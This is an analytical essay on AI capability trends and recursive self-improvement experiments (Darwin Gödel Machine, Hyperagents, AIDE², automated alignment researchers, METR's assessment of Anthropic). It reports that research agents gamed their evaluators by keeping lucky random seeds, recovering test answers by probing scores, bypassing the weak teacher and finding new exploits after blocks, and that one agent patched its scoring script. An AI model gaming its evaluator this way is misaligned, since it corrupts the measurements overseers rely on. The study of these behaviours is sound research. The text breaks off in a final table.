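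*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the quality of the base model and one for its reasoning. The paper was meant to show that progress might plateau, but in its analysis, reasoning models arrived before improvement in base models began to slow. It estimates that the slowdown began on November 21, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

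They also prove that growth slows in steps when several such curves follow one another. Suppose capability is the product of three S-curves whose midpoints are far apart. Each curve grows exponentially until its midpoint and then flattens, so the overall growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that haven't reached their midpoints. It falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Capability plateaus only when the last curve flattens, and it never plateaus if new technologies keep arriving in time.

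Ge and colleagues put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, which suggested that a plateau might be near, although they presented this as a plausible alternative and not a firm forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released already departed from their curve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly in abilities relevant to AI research. A technology can evidently have much more room to improve than a curve fitted to its early results suggests.

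Progress that levels off may not restart, as the history of airspeed records shows. According to Astral Codex Ten, propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, and each raised the record until it reached its own limit. The record has stayed at the ramjets' limit, about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody has had enough reason to pay for a successor. Such a plateau can last for decades and ends only if someone wants to go further, which AI companies currently have a very strong reason to do.

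### Finding the next paradigm in time

Genewein and colleagues distinguish paradigm shifts from smaller changes that extend current methods, such as letting a model keep learning after its release. They expect paradigm shifts mainly when current methods reach a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while adding computing power to the old one still improves results. On this view, progress would slow briefly, with "a few months of confusion" while companies tried out proposals that were already available, and then resume from where it had left off.

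Several candidates for the next paradigm already exist. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li have founded companies to develop world models, which learn how a physical environment changes and responds to actions. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. These companies began work while language models were still improving quickly, so at least the search for the next paradigm overlaps with the current one.

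Researchers may have fewer alternatives to draw on, however. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes research by Lu, Bao and colleagues on computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They suggest that a breakthrough draws so many researchers to the winning approach that fewer different ideas remain for the next one. This hypothesis is about how scientists choose topics and doesn't show that transformers are near a technical limit. If it is right, the next breakthrough would tend to take longer to arrive after a very successful paradigm.

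Without a better theory, one can estimate the wait for the next major change from the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so Astral Codex Ten puts the median wait for something equally important at nine more years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. This rule ignores everything known about AI research, including how many more people now work on it and how much AI itself contributes.

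AI could prevent a slowdown by finding the next paradigm before improvements to the current one run out. So far it has mostly improved types of methods that people had already invented. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) had an AI system improve DeltaNet, an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less computation on long texts. The system's designs outperformed those of human experts. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), teams of AI agents improved a later version of DeltaNet by adding a second kind of memory. They found the design using models with 150 million parameters, and the improvement held at 1.3 billion. Giving the agents backgrounds in different disciplines led them to explore a wider range of mechanisms and find better designs.

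In both cases people had chosen the starting point and the tests. Choosing a new direction is harder to learn, because confirming success takes a long time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An AI that can't yet design a useful test would probably struggle to recognise a new paradigm if existing tests didn't measure its advantages.

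A new paradigm can also look unimpressive in small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks they largely replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, but 29 times as much to reach a higher level. An AI that tested thousands of ideas on small models would therefore underrate any idea whose advantage grew with scale. If it kept only changes that improved its scores immediately, as the repair agent might, it could repeatedly reject the next paradigm and keep refining the old one until almost no improvement was left to find. It could avoid this by testing some weak-looking ideas at larger scale, but each test would take computing power away from improvements that already worked.

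## What happens when agents improve themselves in experiments

In Liu and colleagues' equation, Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ), an improver I uses feedback Φ to change a system X. The system can keep getting better while the improver stays the same, but the process becomes recursive only when the improver gets better too. In the staged model, agents have to make the improver better themselves, and their gains have to last long enough to support later ones.

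In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a 630-line program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits the script, trains the model for a fixed amount of computing time, typically five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result is better. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the program running for two days, that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, and that the same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. These gains lasted, but the program improved only the script and did not make the agent a better researcher.

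Researchers had already used similar loops to train models on their own output. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and its developers train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. A self-rewarding model also judges its own answers. Such a model is part of its own improver because it produces the training data and sometimes the judgments, but people designed the rest of the procedure, which stays fixed.

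A rising score can't show that an improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes too. Let g(X, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on system X. A single run measures g(X₀, I₀), then g(X₁, I₁), and so on, but never g(X₀, I₁), the later improver's gain on the original system. In their audit of 114 self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first system and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first and a later improver on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equal. Gains can also shrink as a system approaches its best possible score, even while the improver gets better. A longer run doesn't solve the problem, but a swap test does, because it measures the missing gains, such as g(X₀, I₁).

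### Agents that edit their own code

Several groups have tried to make the process recursive by letting agents edit their own harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its past tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. This is the closest real system to the imagined repair agent, which also used its own logs to decide what to change. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

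Later systems varied the design. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changed the rule for choosing which agents produce new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine had used a handwritten procedure to turn logs into instructions, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents rewrite that procedure too. With AIDE², *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does machine learning research. The underlying models stayed frozen in all four experiments.

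| System | What could change | How the system judged changes | Length of run | Score at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench | 80 new versions | 20% to 50% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | 60 tasks from the same benchmark | 800 task attempts | 40% to 56.7% |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the procedure that modifies it | Agreement with real decisions to accept or reject research papers, and robot training tasks | 100 new versions | 0 to 0.71 on papers, 0.06 to 0.37 on robots |
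| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Hidden scores on AI research tasks | 99 proposed versions | 0.703 to 0.778 |

The agents made real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself a more precise editing tool, then learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. AIDE² ran for eight days, and its final agent matched or beat a commercial agent that people had developed over two years. The comparison used four benchmarks that had played no part in selecting the final agent. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated, by raising its score without doing the intended job, fell from 55% to 32%.

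Progress was uneven. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. The program built on them anyway, and their descendants eventually outperformed every earlier agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of old versions, so that each change built on the latest working version, one bad change made the next improvement harder and the results were worse. Removing the archive hurt Hyperagents even more, and its median score on research papers stayed at zero. These agents needed to keep old versions, but the best results came from a search that sometimes built on versions that were worse than their parents. This counts against the claim that each gain must settle before work on the next begins.

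The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides some evidence that layers depend on one another. With its original harness, the agent solved about 20% of tasks using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% using the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evolved harness raised these scores to 50% and 59.5%, so the newer model helped only with the evolved harness. With o3-mini, the same harness raised the score only from 23% to 33%.

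### Whether the improver gets better

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. That version improved early, but its gains soon tapered off. In Hyperagents, the median score on research papers stayed at zero with a fixed improver and reached 0.71 with an editable one. These comparisons are good evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon contain different systems, so the comparisons don't test whether a later improver does better than an earlier one when both start from the same system.

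An agent's own score also poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. On 60 software tasks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between the two of only 0.29 when the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the agents and 0.44 with SICA, another self-editing agent. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead counts the successes of an agent's whole family. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two offspring solve 20 and 22, while agent B solves 26 and its offspring solve 30 and 34. A has the higher score, but A's family solved 40% of its tasks and B's family 50%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. The correlation with this measure was 0.78. On the same budget, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. That is a difference of only two tasks, so the correlations are stronger evidence. They suggest that a process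 that perfected its best version and built only on that one would often choose the wrong version to build on.

The best evidence that agents can make a better improver comes from Hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on research papers and robot training and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then held each improver fixed while it produced up to 50 new versions of the agent that did the grading. The median gains in grading accuracy were:

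| Agent that does the task | Improver | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.10 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the evolved improver, and the benefit carried over to a subject the improver had never worked on. Part of the gain may come from fixing the answer format, because the original agent scored zero for using the wrong one. Liu and colleagues also point out that producing the same number of versions doesn't necessarily take the same resources.

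Without being instructed to, the evolved improvers recorded scores across versions and saved their diagnoses for later use. One improver noted that accuracy on research papers had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier correction had gone too far and the agent was accepting 94% of papers. A later note set out explicit grounds for rejection. This resembles the staged model's system thinking on a small scale, and the memory served the same purpose as the repair agent's note store. However, the agents began the next change before they had finished fixing their last correction.

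Over a longer run, the evolved improver's advantage nearly disappeared. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, the evolved agents reached 0.64 on mathematics grading and the original agents 0.61, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvers in AIDE² also nearly tied. Srikanth and colleagues compared version 47, as an improver of research agents, with the human-designed agent that had produced it, running each three times for 50 steps. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40. With only three runs each, this difference could be luck. If it is real, a better improver may reach a similar level sooner without going higher.

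MetaRSI-v1 is a partial exception, since its updated improver was still ahead after five rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the comparison counted the resources used to update the improver separately, so it doesn't establish that the update was worth them. These experiments are good evidence that agents can improve an improver once, but none shows improvers getting better by increasing amounts.

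### Why the gains flatten

An agent can learn only from differences that its evaluator can detect. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its evaluator accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator accepts 60 right ones and four wrong ones. If training on these answers makes the model as accurate as they are, its accuracy rises to about 94%. But its remaining mistakes are of the kind the evaluator misses. In the next round the evaluator accepts every answer, so the model learns nothing new and its accuracy stays the same.

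Without a checker, only 60% of the training answers would be right, so even the first round would bring no gain, and repeated rounds could narrow the range of the model's answers.

Chen and colleagues cite a case in which a model was trained on its own judgments. As training went on, its judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the model's accuracy on a hidden test didn't change. Judges built on other model families accepted the same wrong answers. In a robotics study they also cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed its task.

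Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues express this as

measured gain = true gain + λ × rise in the first judge's bias

where λ is 0 if the second judge's errors have nothing to do with the first's, and 1 if both judges make the same errors. Suppose an agent has learned that the first judge likes long answers, and this has added ten points to its score. If λ is 0.8, the second judge will report eight points of improvement even if the answers are no better.

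A fair evaluator can also be too imprecise. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and each takes a separate 60-task test, their scores will typically differ by about nine points by luck alone. Detecting a real improvement of two points with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 tasks per test. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this number but doesn't remove the problem. An agent finds the large improvements first because they stand out from the noise. Later it may propose many small but real improvements that the test can't distinguish from luck, and the curve of its scores flattens although there is still room to improve.

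Noise can also create progress where there is none. Suppose a loop tests N useless changes and keeps any that score higher than everything before them. The i-th version tested, counting the original, has a 1 in i chance of holding the record, so the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

If an agent makes 99 changes and none affects its ability, noise alone will still produce an average of 4.2 new best scores. The best score will rise on average by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

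AIDE² tested 99 changes and accepted seven. Two more runs of the same procedure accepted two and four, for an average of about 4.3, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. The number of accepted changes is therefore no evidence of improvement, and the evidence for AIDE² has to come from the four separate benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection but by only 16.5 points on the full set.

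More careful testing before a change becomes permanent can prevent many such errors. Chen and colleagues describe an acceptance rule called REUSE, which reduced the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in their experiments. This is a good argument for consolidation, because an agent that accepts a useless change builds everything that follows on it. It is also a reason to repeat experiments. Of the 90 studies in the audit that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs.

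Even with a good evaluator, gains tend to shrink as easy improvements run out. In a larger experiment on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark, the Huxley-Gödel Machine started at 53.2% and reached 61.4% after 8,000 task attempts. The smaller experiment produced about twice the gain with a tenth as many attempts. The larger run started from a higher score, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they fit the usual pattern of diminishing returns.

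### What follows a flat stretch

A graph of the best score so far always looks like a staircase, because the line stays level until a new version sets a record. The flat stretches don't have to correspond to anything in the agent. In AIDE²'s main run, the system accepted proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the best score twice stayed level through 21 failed proposals in a row. During these stretches the system was searching for the next gain, which it found without any human redesign, and it didn't need to wait for the last gain to settle.

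The final AIDE² agent had acquired its own way of dealing with plateaus. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final one divides its work among five strategies, such as careful revision and complete rewriting. Every five steps, it continues the best solution so far with a different strategy, so it can try another approach when progress stalls without discarding what it has achieved. Another change replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made prompts between seven and 50 times shorter on the separate benchmarks. The final agent also gained a memory of recurring errors, which switches on when at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs.

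In one task, the agent even repaired its evaluator. The scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, so the agent added a small patch to stop one failure from ruining the whole evaluation. Agents can therefore sometimes remove a limit imposed by their evaluator, at least when it comes from an obvious bug.

It's less clear that these changes form the layers the staged model requires. Each accepted version of AIDE² became the starting point for the next, but a later feature may not depend on an earlier one. Srikanth and colleagues found that one feature, a rule against choosing solutions with unusually lucky scores, never changed a choice in the agent's runs on the separate benchmarks. They couldn't tell which other parts mattered. To find out, they would have to remove the earlier changes one at a time and see whether the later ones still worked. The order is also uncertain,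 because version 47 did better than version 85 on two of the four benchmarks.

The larger jumps came from new models. Wang and colleagues used the same simple starting agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine but ran it on GPT-5 mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent solved 40% of the 60 tasks before editing any of its code, compared with 20% in the original experiment. Changing the model produced a gain about two-thirds as large as the one the original agent achieved in 80 rounds of self-editing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that reached 78.3% on the 60-task set with another model. A table of such scores over time could easily look like a series of self-improvement stages, even though much of the rise came from people switching to newer models.

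A harness may also need a sufficiently good model before it can improve itself. *Dalek* (2026) describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This supports the claim that later layers depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't show whether the model's abilities had to stabilise first. SICA may have met the opposite limit, because *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) records "Agent Framework Saturation" as SICA's critical negative result.

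The designers of the four systems in the first table did not give them the option of retraining their own models, so none moved on to retraining when changes to its harness became less productive. Zhang and colleagues considered retraining for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it to future work because of the computing it would require. One run that changed only the harness already took about two weeks. These experiments include many small gains after flat stretches, but no case in which an agent exhausted one kind of improvement and started a new kind by itself.

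### Claude agents as alignment researchers

Agents had more freedom in an Anthropic project from April 2026 on how weak models can supervise strong ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) treats this as a stand-in for the future problem of people having to supervise AI more capable than they are. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum.

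The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

The best possible student is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible student 80%, the two researchers' student, which recovered 23% of the gap, would be right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' student, which recovered 97%, would be right 79.4% of the time. The researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods. The agents took five days and worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

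People chose the problem and the scoring, and also gave each agent a different general direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and made slower progress. But prescribing every step made the results worse. The agents did better when they could choose to run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment. They could therefore direct much of the research themselves, but they needed help to explore a wide enough range of ideas.

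At first, the agents' best methods became more complex as their scores rose, but later the scores kept rising while complexity barely changed. The agents regularly removed parts of a method to see whether they mattered, so they could replace or simplify earlier work rather than having to build on it.

The agents also found ways to exploit the evaluator. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found others. The researchers had chosen the chat data behind the 97% figure because it was harder to exploit. But the agents could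 submit answers as often as they liked, so some of the gain may have come from selecting lucky results.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It added only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they had tried only one simple way of getting it. The failure may therefore be due more to that attempt than to the method. Still, an improvement to small models is a weak foundation for the next generation if people have to redesign it before it works on a large one.

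A follow-up project in August had more success with transfer. Anthropic (2026) had agents look for training methods that would make models less deceptive, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents' ideas also did better than those of experienced researchers, although the comparison was between the average of the agents' best ideas and the average of all the human ones. The larger model had only nine billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the method would work on a frontier model.

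In both projects, the agents improved methods for training other models, while the Claude models that did the research stayed the same. Anthropic could make the process recursive by using such methods to train the next Claude and giving it the same research problems. A swap test between the old and new Claude would then show whether the new one was better at the research.

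## What the pace of frontier AI shows

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Without a swap test between an old model and its successor, the main evidence about this larger loop is how quickly each new model improves on the last. If self-improvement proceeds in stages with plateaus between them, capability should repeatedly flatten and then rise again.

### How METR measures time horizons

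METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half.

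A model therefore often fails at tasks as long as its time horizon, and completes some that are longer. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and half of 12-hour tasks, which is close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, has a b of about 0.56. The curve predicts that it will also complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks. The tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually need colleagues for a project that lasts months. A model with a horizon of several months couldn't necessarily replace an employee for that long.

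### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

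| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Old | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10-fold |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth was faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He noted that there had been no very large jumps in progress, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

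In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different tasks. January's doubling time of 89 days (about 2.9 months) and November's 3.6 months also come from different tasks, so the difference between them is not good evidence of a slowdown. Nor does it support the idea that doubling times kept getting shorter during 2026.

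The best candidate for a plateau is the year after the release of GPT-4. On the new tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version. The seven-month trend would have taken the horizon to about eight minutes by then. Claude 3 Opus, released the following March, was still at about four minutes. But on the old tasks, the two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so whether this was a plateau depends on which tasks one uses.

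By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour, so a flat year came before a period of very fast growth. This is the closest match in the record to the staged model. However, Epoch AI's broader measures didn't level off before reasoning models arrived. AI also did little AI research in 2023, so even a real plateau that year would be evidence about progress made by people, not about self-improvement.

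### Work that is hard to check

Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They do worse on tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is again slow or unclear feedback, which gives reinforcement learning little to learn from. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought fully understanding them would take much more work.

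AI capability can vary widely between kinds of task, even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by March 2026, public models with a good harness had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The horizon was much shorter at 90% reliability. METR estimated that Opus 4.6, one of the best public models at the time, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's more varied tasks.

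Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so judgement is developing alongside coding, though it is behind. This counts against interpreting the gap as the boundary between a coding stage and a judgement stage, as someone who believed in the staged model might.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons measure what AI can do, but not how much it contributes to its own improvement. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that contribution at one company.

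METR had unusually close access for an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 staff members and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

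METR's access was limited. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to try the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but it covers only well-specified tasks.

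The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

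When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The baseline also matters because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. It thought other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

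In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Such redactions can matter. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but not yet twofold. The private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated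 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

### A jump or a faster trend

One large jump could account for a doubling of the average pace, and that would fit the staged model better than a lasting change in speed would. Anthropic's best candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

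If Mythos Preview brought eight months' progress in two months, and the other ten months of the year went at the old speed, Anthropic would have made 18 months' progress in a year, an average speed-up of 1.5. That is at the bottom of METR's interval, so it is hard to tell a single jump from a faster trend using the average alone. The models that came afterwards are better evidence of which one happened.

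Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also thought they made a lasting change more plausible, though it didn't consider the question settled.

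A plateau is hard to identify even with inside information. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes an internal model called Model 2 that was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The commentary's guess is that Anthropic hadn't given Model 2 many general skills because it was meant only for internal work. Someone with only the index might conclude that capability was levelling off just as the model became much more useful for building its successor.

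### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI may be making its researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Suppose training compute and better software normally contribute equally to growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its usual rate, software has to contribute three times its usual growth. If software normally contributes two-thirds of the growth, it has to contribute two and a half times as much as usual. Cotra widens the range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

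Software progress also depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff reported, but the match is weak confirmation because Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain and METR put little weight on the staff's answers.

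Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher the output of ten people, since ten people working together get in each other's way. If researchers working at that speed soon build AI that makes them faster still, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

METR's finding doesn't show that the acceleration will compound in this way. A company that goes from one steady pace to another twice as fast has accelerated once. It would keep accelerating only in a self-amplifying regime, where Burtsev's reproduction number is above 1, and METR published no figure that would let us calculate that number. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did find no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic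 redacted the details of that analysis.

The strongest reply concerns computing power for experiments. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers can write tests in hours instead of days, but the tests still need time on a cluster, electricity and clean data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this point to estimate AI's contribution differently. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in research compute.

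Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and 20% to other causes.

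The reply also greatly affects Cotra's estimate. The table uses Cotra's simple model, assumes that software normally contributes half of progress, and attributes the entire speed-up to AI and any extra research compute. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift with unchanged experiment compute | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises equally |
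|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 | 4.6 | 21 | 4.6 |

METR's range of estimates is therefore compatible with AI making researchers 20% faster or 20 times faster. With METR's main estimate of 1.9, the uplift could be almost eightfold or less than threefold, depending on how much research compute Anthropic added.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that extra computing power costs about the same per unit however much a company buys. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing power, and AI's share would be larger. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. The share also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers so productive, AI was still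 the original cause.

The distinction between the two inputs matters for the extrapolation, though, because a company can copy a better model to all its researchers in a day but can't copy chips. If a quarter of its chips are already running experiments, it can double that number twice by taking chips from training and customers, and then it has to wait for new ones. Cotra's one-year figure therefore looks too aggressive to me as a central estimate, though the evidence doesn't exclude it.

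### How the scale changes the curve

The shape of a capability curve depends partly on its units. Chess players and AI models that compete head to head often have Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points implies winning odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Suppose the best model gains 100 points a year and plays the original version each year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
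|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
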